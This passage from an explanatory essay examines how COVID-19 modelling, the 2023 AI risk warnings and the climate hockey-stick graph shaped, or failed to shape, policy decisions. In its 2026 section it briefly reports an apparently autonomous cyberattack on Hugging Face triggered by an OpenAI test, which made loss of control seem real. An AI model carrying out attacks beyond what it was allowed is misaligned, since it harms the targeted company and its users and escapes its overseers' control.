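Hospital capacity was the main concern for the rest of the week. Documents released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that SAGE supported closing schools to keep demand for intensive care within capacity. On 18 March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, sent Johnson a paper called "Protecting London", which calculated that London's intensive care units would fill in 15 days if cases doubled every five or six days. Johnson announced the school closures that evening.

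Two days later he ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to close. The same day, the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, warned that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. Its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) adds that London would very probably run out of capacity by the end of the month even if ministers acted immediately, because new measures would take two or three weeks to affect admissions.

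At about this time, ministers heard that London had 15 days left, or nine in the worst case. Minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry record their target of lengthening the doubling time from between five and seven days to 21, so that demand would peak below the NHS's emergency capacity, like the low curve under the chart's dashed line.

On 22 March London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Johnson that people were ignoring the advice and that thousands of lives were in danger. By 23 March, SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's units would be full within ten days. Almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days, according to the Inquiry's report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). That evening Johnson told the country to stay at home.

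### The wrong doubling time, and Italy

HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* explains that the estimate of how far Britain was behind Italy depended on the doubling time. On 12 March Italy had about 25 times as many confirmed cases as the UK, or just over four and a half doublings. That growth takes four weeks if cases double every six days but only two if they double every three, and advisers who thought they had a month to prepare had about a fortnight.

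Vallance told a House of Commons committee in July 2020 that SAGE changed its advice in mid-March because modellers saw the doubling time fall to three days, and because they realised that the epidemic was further along than they had thought. The dates support the second reason better than the first. Johnson still spoke of cases doubling every five or six days on 16 March, and SAGE's minutes gave five to seven days on 18 March. The three-day estimate can help explain the lockdown on 23 March, but not the change of plan a week earlier.

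The error affected how urgently the government acted more than whether it needed to act. Even with the slower doubling time, Whitty's paper gave London only 15 days. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July.

The disaster in Italy, another rich European country, was on television every night, but that was not enough by itself to change British policy in February. Hallett called February "a lost month" and concluded that the mass deaths in Italy should have prompted urgent planning.

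In March, however, Italy affected the projections. Report 9 explains that Ferguson's team had just revised its estimates of intensive care demand, partly based on what had happened in Italy, and that earlier planning had assumed half as much demand. Events in Lombardy therefore helped to double the peak that officials were comparing with the capacity line. They also made the projection easier to believe, since anybody could see what happened when a hospital ran out of beds.

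### The White House

American officials saw Imperial's results at about the same time. On 16 March President Trump asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people for 15 days, and Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, mentioned new findings from a British model. By 18 March, CNN was reporting that Britain and the United States had changed strategy after Report 9.

Trump soon wanted to relax the guidelines, and on 24 March he said he hoped to reopen the country by Easter. Five days later he extended the guidelines to the end of April. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, said that he and Birx had shown Trump the projections in the Oval Office and that Trump understood them at once. Trump himself cited the figure of 2.2 million deaths, but he also talked at length about bodies outside a hospital in Queens, near where he grew up. The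 *New York Times* reported that he was also influenced by polls showing that voters wanted the restrictions to continue.

The famous slide came last, on 31 March, when Birx showed reporters a tall curve for an epidemic without intervention, with 1.5 million to 2.2 million deaths, and a much lower one with 100,000 to 240,000. Trump had announced the extension two days earlier, so the presentation explained a decision he had already made. Similar numbers had probably helped persuade him in private, but the main evidence for this is Fauci's account, and Fauci had good reason to describe the president as a quick learner. The White House did not explain how it had calculated the range. The US death toll passed 240,000 in November.

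### What did the persuading

Rising case numbers probably did not persuade the British government to change course, because its plan had always assumed that cases would rise. A steeper curve alone would have meant only that the peak was coming sooner. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* describes how, until 14 and 15 March, Whitty and Vallance advised waiting until nearer the peak to impose restrictions, partly because they feared the public would tire of them.

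The comparison with hospital capacity is the most likely to have persuaded the government. It appears in the whiteboard notes, Cummings's message, Johnson's statement, the advice on schools, Whitty's paper and the modellers' warning, all within a week. In February the government knew that capacity was limited but had no estimate of when the country would reach the limit. Once advisers had estimated both the epidemic curve and hospital capacity, they could give Johnson a deadline. A prime minister can learn much more from "London runs out of intensive care beds in 15 days" than from a doubling time, because most people underestimate what a doubling time implies.

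NHS capacity was less fixed than the line suggested, because the NHS could add beds and the ministers' estimate included only some of the plans to do so. In April intensive care units expanded into corridors and side rooms, but BBC News reports that the NHS never had to turn away emergency patients. The country had been in lockdown for weeks by then, which may explain this, although a sceptic could say that the warnings exaggerated the danger.

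Johnson also needed people to interpret the graphs for him. Vallance told the Inquiry that it was "hard work" to make sure the prime minister understood a particular graph, and wrote in his diary that July that Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times. NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 2 week 6* adds that Johnson found it difficult to absorb how lockdowns flatten the curve. Hallett heard that many ministers also lacked confidence with technical material. A projection on a website was therefore unlikely to change Johnson's mind by itself. On 14 March, his closest adviser gave the explanation, drawing by hand. In the experiment on US state legislators, an insider's briefing had also worked better than an outsider's.

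Much of the account of that weekend comes from Cummings, who presents himself as the person who forced the change, so it should be treated with some caution. The photographs and messages show that the meetings took place and what was on the boards, but not what Johnson was thinking. France and other neighbours were also closing schools, and Vallance had changed his view by 15 March, so Johnson might have reached the same decision without the whiteboard.

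The modelling in Report 9 had informed policy "in recent weeks", according to the government's page for the report, and the whiteboard meeting came two days before publication. Ferguson sat on SAGE, so his results could reach ministers without the report. Its publication was therefore not the sudden revelation that some newspapers described.

Politics also partly shaped what modellers studied. John Edmunds, another member of the modelling group, told the Inquiry that modellers were slow to examine lockdowns in detail because they did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable. Officials therefore saw fewer projections of the policy they eventually chose.

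METR's chart of AI time horizons has no equivalent of the hospital capacity line on epidemic charts, so a briefer cannot yet use it to give an official a deadline for action.

### The backlash

Report 9's fame drew criticism of its software. Ferguson had tweeted in March that the code was more than 13 years old and had thousands of undocumented lines. After Imperial released a tidied version in the spring, programmers complained that it was badly written and that two runs with the same settings could give different results. Some commentators concluded that Britain had locked down because of a software bug.

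Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the public code independently and reproduced the report's main results, apart from small differences. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to repeat the run and a record of the certificate issued by Eglen's checking scheme. His reproduction answers the charge that the published numbers came from a glitch, but it does not show that the model's assumptions were right, since a program can correctly calculate the consequences of a bad assumption.

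The assumptions can be defended because the comparison between policies did not depend much on them. Report 9 found a similar ranking of policies with 2.0 to 2.6 new infections per case and death rates between 0.25% and 1%. The case for acting also rested on several other teams' models and on the simple arithmetic of doubling. Neither needed Imperial's code, so critics who concentrated on Imperial's model, the best known, did not refute that evidence.

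The figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that the UK took no action. Some critics mistakenly called it a failed prediction because the country had recorded fewer than 45,000 deaths by the end of June. Any successful warning of this kind is open to the same complaint.

Criticism of a British chart that autumn was fairer. On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, and Vallance presented slides to justify it. One showed worst-case scenarios from several modelling teams, the highest reaching about 4,000 deaths a day in December. The modellers had produced these scenarios weeks earlier, assuming no new government measures, and the team behind the highest curve had since produced lower figures. A separate slide projecting the next six weeks contained an error, and the government later reduced its upper estimate from about 1,500 deaths a day to 1,000.

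On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the government for using figures without promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind them, and warned that this could confuse people and undermine their confidence. Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, had told the House of Commons the day before that the figures seemed chosen to support the policy. Her complaint was harder to dismiss than the attack on Imperial's code, because the public had seen an outdated scenario when the government most needed people to believe it.

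The modellers took much of the blame. Hallett found that the government had used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the lockdown, and that newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when those scenarios did not occur. Ministers had encouraged people to hold scientists responsible. Between 17 March and 17 April, they used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences, which made political decisions sound like scientific ones.

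The lockdown did not depend on the disputed chart. Infections were rising, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised the government for waiting too long that autumn. A graph of past hospital data would have been less dramatic than 4,000 deaths a day, but much harder for opponents to discredit.

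## What governments did after the AI warnings of 2023

When governments took up the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, they had mainly expert warnings rather than the kind of graphs ministers had during COVID-19, because METR did not publish its time-horizon chart until 2025. That makes 2023 the best real test of what expert warnings can do without a famous chart. The test is imperfect because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, only four months before the first of the warnings, may also have influenced governments.

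### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It also called for permanent measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm. A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually passed 31,000.

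In early May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to talk more openly about AI. He told an MIT conference that he was not sure there was a solution, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories included well-known scientists and company heads, and the Center for AI Safety also listed a former president of Estonia and professors from Chinese universities. The center noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Because the statement made no specific demand, officials found it much easier to quote than the pause letter.

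| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter |
| April 2023 | Members of the European Parliament reply to the letter |
| Early May 2023 | Hinton announces his departure from Google |
| 4 May 2023 | The White House meets the heads of four AI companies |
| 24 May 2023 | The British prime minister meets the heads of three |
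| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement |
| July 2023 | Leading companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Closed Senate forums on AI begin |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit, and the launch of the UK and US safety institutes |

### Britain

The clearest evidence of an official acting on the warnings comes from Britain. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak retweeted it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In early June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. On 26 October, a week before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, he quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks,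 leaders have a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

He then announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test new models. He also proposed an international expert panel inspired by the IPCC. The panel's work became the *International AI Safety Report*. Heads of government rarely cite a warning publicly as a reason for a decision.

Sunak had other reasons. He told the same audience that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and Fortune (2023) described the summit as part of an effort to put Britain at the forefront of AI. Some of the work also predated the statement. In April, the government had announced the £100 million taskforce that led to the institute. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential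 threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023) reported that they discussed "existential threats", among other subjects.

All three company heads signed the extinction statement six days later, so they had probably given Sunak much the same warning in private. If so, the public statement deserves less of the credit, but expert warnings in general still deserve just as much.

The warnings did not change Sunak's mind about legislation. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch". In October, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The extinction statement left the choice of response to him, and his response required very little of AI companies.

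### The United States

The first American response was cooler. On 30 March a Fox News reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about the pause letter. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she said "We have seen the letter" and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published before ChatGPT was released, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. When the reporter read out AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, she laughed at the reporter's delivery and later thanked him "for the drama". Five days later a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be," as Miller reported for the Associated Press.

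On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped in. The White House's published account mentions the blueprint and other earlier federal work, but not the letter or Hinton. Governments seldom credit their critics, so this omission is only weak evidence that the warnings had no influence. Journalists did connect the meeting to the warnings. McCabe called it the administration's most visible effort to confront growing calls for regulation in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*.

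Congress held hearings and forums on AI in 2023 but did not pass a comprehensive AI law. In the week after the letter became news, Senator Gary Peters said his committee had recently held a hearing on AI and would hold more, so some of this activity did not depend on the letter. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a different committee. From September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, brought company heads and researchers together in closed forums.

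The executive order was the most substantial American decision. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and directed the Commerce Department to issue guidance on watermarks. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings in which Biden questioned technology executives and campaigners before signing the order.

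Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told them that President Biden had been impressed and alarmed by seeing fake images of himself and his dog, reading bad AI poetry, and learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement appears in their account.

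Reed's account is a colourful story told to reporters and only a partial record of how the White House drafted a long order, and the executives Biden questioned may well have repeated their warnings. But the account fits García Martínez's experience in Westminster, where a demonstration often surprised lawmakers who had underestimated AI. The overlap between the order and the pause letter is also weak evidence that the letter influenced the order, because watermarks and safety testing were common proposals by then.

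### Brussels and the United Nations

In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns and agreed that AI needed serious political attention, but rejected its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and called for a global summit. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the act, called the letter "another signal" that this attention was needed, according to Fox News.

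The EU kept the promise. The act became law in 2024 and covers foundation models, which makes it the strictest measure with a documented link to the warnings. However, the twelve politicians first named a different prompt, the public's sudden access to powerful AI and what they called "exponential performance improvements" over the previous year. The phrase describes a trend, but they did not include a chart. The EU had also been working on the act for about two years before the letter appeared.

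Other leaders quoted the extinction warning but committed to little. In June, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that the alarm was loudest among the developers themselves and that the world must take it seriously (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited the warning when she proposed a global panel on AI similar to the IPCC (ANSA, 2023).

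### Was it ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is the main rival explanation for the governments' actions, and it is hard to rule out because it probably influenced the experts as well as the officials. The pause letter, for example, called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The pause letter cites books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI. These books appeared years before ChatGPT and did not prompt summits or safety institutes. Expert warnings therefore seem to have led to such action only once officials could try an AI product for themselves.

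ChatGPT alone does not easily explain why governments responded as they did. A chatbot that writes essays and makes things up gives officials reasons to worry about cheating, privacy and misinformation, but no obvious reason to set up a state laboratory to test for the most extreme risks. Most likely, ChatGPT put AI on the agenda, and the warnings helped bring catastrophic risks into the discussion.

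Most American state legislators kept to more familiar subjects. States had already introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, and both houses of Congress had formed AI caucuses by 2019. In 2023 alone, states introduced 191 bills and enacted 14. Many of the new laws dealt with particular uses of AI, such as police work, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising.

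A survey of elected county, municipal and township officials gives a rough measure of how opinion changed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares 524 officials who answered in spring 2022 with 504 who answered in spring 2023:

| Share of officials who… | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| agreed (Republicans only) | 43% | 68% |
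| agreed (Democrats only) | 75% | 84% |
| expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

The increase among Republicans looks much larger than among Democrats, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Officials' views on particular effects AI might have between 2025 and 2050, such as job losses or misinformation, did not change significantly. Their support for specific policies, such as stronger antitrust rules, did not change significantly either. The survey could have missed moderate changes in support for policies because each official answered only about a third of the policy questions. Each question got roughly 170 answers a year, so a change of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

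More officials wanted regulation in general and expected a bad long-term outcome, but views on nearer harms did not clearly change. This is roughly what one would expect if warnings of distant catastrophe had reached officials, but ChatGPT could have had the same effect. The second round took place in May and June 2023, after ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's departure, and partly after the extinction statement. The researchers also questioned different people each year, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. They note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the wider surge in AI regulation, but do not rule out other causes.

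### How long it lasted

Companies did not pause and went on to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. No government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had wanted as a fallback.

The next major test was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, although he accepted much of the case for it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wanted something closer to a trend chart before he would act, and refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

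The lack of evidence may not have been Newsom's real objection, since asking for more evidence can be a polite way to refuse. He also complained that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped to craft it and that any suggestion it lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd".

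Newsom vetoed the bill but announced work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). That work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that capabilities had improved rapidly since the veto and that evidence of risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had grown.

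Bommasani and colleagues mostly cited measurements. An OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and a Google model had passed the company's early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own tests. Bommasani and colleagues also defended acting on predictions, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm.

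They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which has provisions on all three. That December, New York enacted its RAISE Act, which also makes large developers publish safety protocols.

California is therefore the best example of measurements helping to produce a law after a warning had failed to produce one. But SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047, which could explain why Newsom signed it even if the virology scores had no influence.

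In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the main federal decision of 2023. He could do this alone because Congress had never put the order into law. His administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Jacobson and colleagues, state legislators often deferred to nonpartisan experts on AI in the early years, but cooperation became harder as AI became part of existing party disputes and lobbyists became better organised.

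Experts kept issuing warnings. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The statement has collected more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

### Congress in 2026

Congress returned to the subject in 2026, after a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test at OpenAI had set off the attack. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes several responses under discussion that September, for which politicians or their aides gave different reasons:

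| Proposed step | Reason given |
|---|---|
| A bipartisan safety bill by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | A warning: the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction |
| Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | An incident: the Hugging Face attack |
| Senator Sanders's closed briefing for lawmakers | Both: the planned speakers included Hinton and a researcher who had helped to investigate the attack |
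| A House committee on AI, backed by Representative Foster | Neither: Foster said that voters kept raising the subject |

None of these politicians is reported to have cited a trend chart. The Senate bill is the strongest sign that one expert's warning can still get legislators to work on a bill, because people close to the negotiations said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. But they spoke anonymously, and Klobuchar's statement mentioned only "commonsense guardrails". OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass safety rules that week.

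The 2023 warnings came soon after ChatGPT's release, and Coxon's came two months after an attack that had made loss of control seem much less hypothetical. In both years, officials took experts more seriously after seeing for themselves what AI could do.

Sanders was also planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, close to what the signatories of 2023 and 2025 had wanted. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law.

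In California, Newsom signed two more laws in 2026. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law includes SB 1047's requirement for a "kill switch" to shut down a model. LaCasse does not report what evidence persuaded Newsom.

### Attention and decisions

A prime minister, a Commission president and a UN secretary-general all cited the warnings within five months. The warnings also contributed to some decisions. The British institute is the most convincing example, because Sunak gave the warning as a reason when he announced the institute. Europe's rules for foundation models are a plausible example.

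The warnings are harder to credit with decisions that restricted companies. Sunak could set up an institute and hold a summit without a new law from Parliament, and few people had a reason to oppose either. A pause would have cost powerful companies a great deal, and SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on them. Newsom already agreed that the danger was real, so his veto suggests that more persuasion about it would not have been enough.

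## The hockey-stick graph and how it was attacked

The hockey-stick graph is a trend chart of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. The line drifts slightly downwards for about nine centuries, like the shaft of an ice hockey stick lying on its side, then climbs steeply in the twentieth century, like the blade. It became an iconic chart, one so widely known that it stands for a whole body of evidence. Critics disputed its mathematics, politicians investigated the scientists who made it, and one of those scientists was still in court over it in 2026. Its history is a good test of whether relying on one famous chart invites attacks on it.

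### How the graph was made

Before about 1850, there were too few thermometers to calculate an average temperature for the whole hemisphere. For earlier centuries, scientists use proxies, which are natural records that vary with climate. For example, trees near the cold edge of their range grow more in warm years, and the chemistry of old ice depends partly on how warm it was when the snow fell.

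*Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1998) combined tree rings, ice cores, corals and long historical records. It used 112 series for the years since 1820, but only 22 went back to 1400. Some series summarized many tree-ring sites so that heavily sampled regions would not dominate.

Mann and his colleagues calibrated their proxies, such as tree rings and ice cores, against thermometer readings. They identified the main patterns in the readings from 1902 to 1980, calculated how each proxy had varied with those patterns, and used these relationships to estimate temperatures in earlier centuries. They then checked their estimates for 1854–1901 against thermometer readings that they had deliberately left out of the calibration. The method assumes that a proxy which followed temperature in the twentieth century also did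 so in the fifteenth, which is difficult to test.

A year later, *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1999) extended the estimates back to the year 1000, using only 12 series for the earliest centuries. The reconstruction failed its statistical tests without one of these, a summary of North American tree rings. High-altitude trees in the western United States strongly influenced this series, and some had grown faster than local temperatures could explain, perhaps because rising carbon dioxide had fertilised them. Mann and colleagues adjusted the series to match trees further north and acknowledged that relying on it required caution.

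Mann, Bradley and Hughes estimated that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled by about 0.02°C per century before industrialisation. The warmest year they found before the twentieth century was 1249, at 0.27°C above the 1902–1980 average, compared with 0.78°C for 1998. A shaded band on their graph showed two standard errors on either side of the line. They concluded that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium, but that the uncertainties ruled out decisive conclusions about the years before 1400.

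### How it became an icon

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001) printed the graph in its first figure, directly below a chart of thermometer readings. At the press conference in Shanghai, the assessment's co-chair, John Houghton, sat in front of a large copy. The *Summary* warned in the caption that the estimates from proxies were much less certain than thermometer readings. In the text, it said only that the twentieth century had "likely" warmed more than any other in a thousand years, and "likely" could mean odds as low as two to one.

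The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) observes that some people took the hockey-stick graph to be the one "definitive" reconstruction, despite its wide error band. The graph also replaced a familiar rough sketch that the IPCC had printed in 1990, which showed a warm Middle Ages and no sign of the warming since 1975. People who thought recent warming was natural preferred the sketch.

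The case for human-caused warming did not depend on the graph. The same summary reported that measured temperatures had risen by about 0.6°C in a century, that snow cover had shrunk by about 10% since the late 1960s, and that mountain glaciers were retreating. Those observations show warming but not its cause, for which the National Research Council pointed to measurements of rising greenhouse gases, calculations of how much heat those gases trap, and experiments with climate models. It called temperature reconstructions supporting evidence and said the scientific consensus would not change substantively if the world had been as warm a thousand years ago as it is today.

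A warm Middle Ages would show that the climate can change naturally, which scientists already accept, but it would not alter the physics of carbon dioxide. It might even be bad news, because a climate that swung widely in response to weak natural influences could also be more sensitive to greenhouse gases.

### The statistical criticism

Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mineral exploration, and the economist Ross McKitrick published their best-known criticism in 2005. It concerned how Mann and colleagues had summarised the tree-ring data. They had used principal component analysis, which combines many series into a few summaries. The first summary gives the most weight to the series that depart furthest from zero, so the choice of zero affects the result. Analysts normally set zero by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, a step called centring, but Mann and colleagues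 subtracted the average for 1902–1980 only.

An example shows why this favours a hockey stick. Suppose a tree's growth index is 0 every year from 1400 to 1901 and 1 every year from 1902 to 1980. Normal centring subtracts the average over the whole period, which is 0.14, and the squares of the resulting values add up to about 68. If the analyst subtracts the twentieth-century average of 1 instead, each of the 502 earlier years becomes −1, and the squares add up to 502. The tree now appears to vary seven times as much, so it gets far more weight, while a tree whose average was the same in both periods gets no extra weight.

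McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, tested the method on 10,000 sets of 70 artificial tree-ring series, which wandered up and down at random but had no underlying trend. With the unusual centring, the first summary had a hockey-stick shape more than 99% of the time, compared with 15% with normal centring. About half of the shapes were upside down, but the later calibration would turn them the right way up. In the real data, 15 of the 70 sites, all high-altitude bristlecone and foxtail pines, accounted for 93% of the variation in the first summary. Mann and colleagues had not described the centring in their 1998 paper, and McIntyre and McKitrick found it in the computer code.

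Mann (2005) had already rejected the charge that centring had created the shape. His reply, *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick*, appeared on a blog that he and other climate scientists had recently started. Replies from people who reran the calculations were more useful. Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, confirmed that the centring was biased but found that McIntyre and McKitrick had exaggerated the effect. They had not put the tree-ring series on a common scale before combining them, which gave the pines too little weight. On their own measure of how closely the first summary resembled a hockey stick, the original method scored 1.6, theirs scored 0.3 and the standard method scored 0.8.

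Huybers also found a mistake in their claim that the reconstruction was statistically insignificant for the early fifteenth century. They had calculated that it needed to score 0.59 to pass, and it had scored 0.51. But the random series they used to set this pass mark varied too little compared with real temperatures. When Huybers corrected this, the pass mark fell to about zero, as in the original paper.

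The first summary was also only one input to the final graph. Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, redid the whole calculation back to 1400. With normal centring, the pattern from the pines moves from the first summary to the fourth, so an analyst who keeps enough summaries still includes it and the final graph barely changes. Wahl and Ammann thought a correction of 0.05–0.10°C was justified for the first half of the fifteenth century, which is small compared with the twentieth-century rise.

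McIntyre and McKitrick were therefore right about the error but overstated how much it mattered. Their objection to the pines has held up better. Correcting the centring does not show that those trees are reliable records of temperature, and the earliest centuries of the graph relied on them heavily.

### Two reports for Congress

In June 2005 Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and his colleague Ed Whitfield wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes to demand data, computer code and details of the scientists' funding. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, called the investigation "misguided and illegitimate" and said it seemed intended to intimidate scientists. Mann published his code that summer. Barton and Boehlert then each sought a separate review.

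Boehlert's request led to the National Research Council report of June 2006. Its panel included John Christy, a well-known critic of mainstream climate projections. The panel had high confidence that recent decades were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years, less confidence about 900 to 1600, and very little about anything earlier. It found Mann's main conclusion, that recent warmth was unprecedented in a thousand years, "plausible". It had even less confidence in his claims about the 1990s and 1998, because estimates for single years and decades are less certain.

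The National Academies' news release *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006) included both the high-confidence and lower-confidence findings in its headline. The summary was accurate, but each side could quote the half it preferred.

Barton turned to the statistician Edward Wegman. Wegman, Scott and Said's *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* (2006) agreed with the criticism of the centring but did not work out how much the centring changed the final graph. RealClimate, the blog Mann helped to found, points out that nobody had asked Wegman to do so. His team also mapped who had published papers with Mann and described a close group whose members could hardly change their minds in public. *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial *Hockey Stick Hokum* (2006), quoted in Climate Audit's *WSJ* (2006), a post on McIntyre's blog, called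 the group a "mutual-admiration society". The House committee put the editorial on its own website.

A blogger called Deep Climate discovered that parts of the report were plagiarised, and in 2011 a journal retracted a paper based on the network analysis. According to the critic whose account DeSmog published, one of Barton's staff had also supplied much of the source material. These problems don't undermine the point about centring, which Huybers had confirmed separately.

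By the hearing on 19 July 2006, the argument had spread far beyond the statistics. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript, *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006), is subtitled "Implications for Climate Change Assessments". DeSmog's *Edward J. Wegman* records that Wegman told the members his team had not been asked to assess whether global warming was real and had no expertise in the subject.

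### Stolen emails and lawsuits

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody stole more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and put them online. In one from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Many commentators took this as a confession that scientists had concealed falling temperatures.

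Jones was writing about a different graph, for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. The "decline" was in the growth of certain northern trees, which stopped following temperature after about 1960, while thermometer readings continued to rise. The "trick" was to add thermometer readings to the proxy series. In 2010, an independent review led by Muir Russell found that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt, but that they had not been open enough. It also found the cover graph misleading because it did not explain what Jones had done. Eight investigations dismissed the renewed arguments against Mann's work, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

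Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded Mann's papers from his former university in 2010, and the state's supreme court ruled against Cuccinelli in 2012. That year Mann sued two writers and their publishers. Rand Simberg, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had accused Mann of having "molested and tortured data" and compared him to Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of child sexual abuse. Mark Steyn had repeated the comparison for *National Review*.

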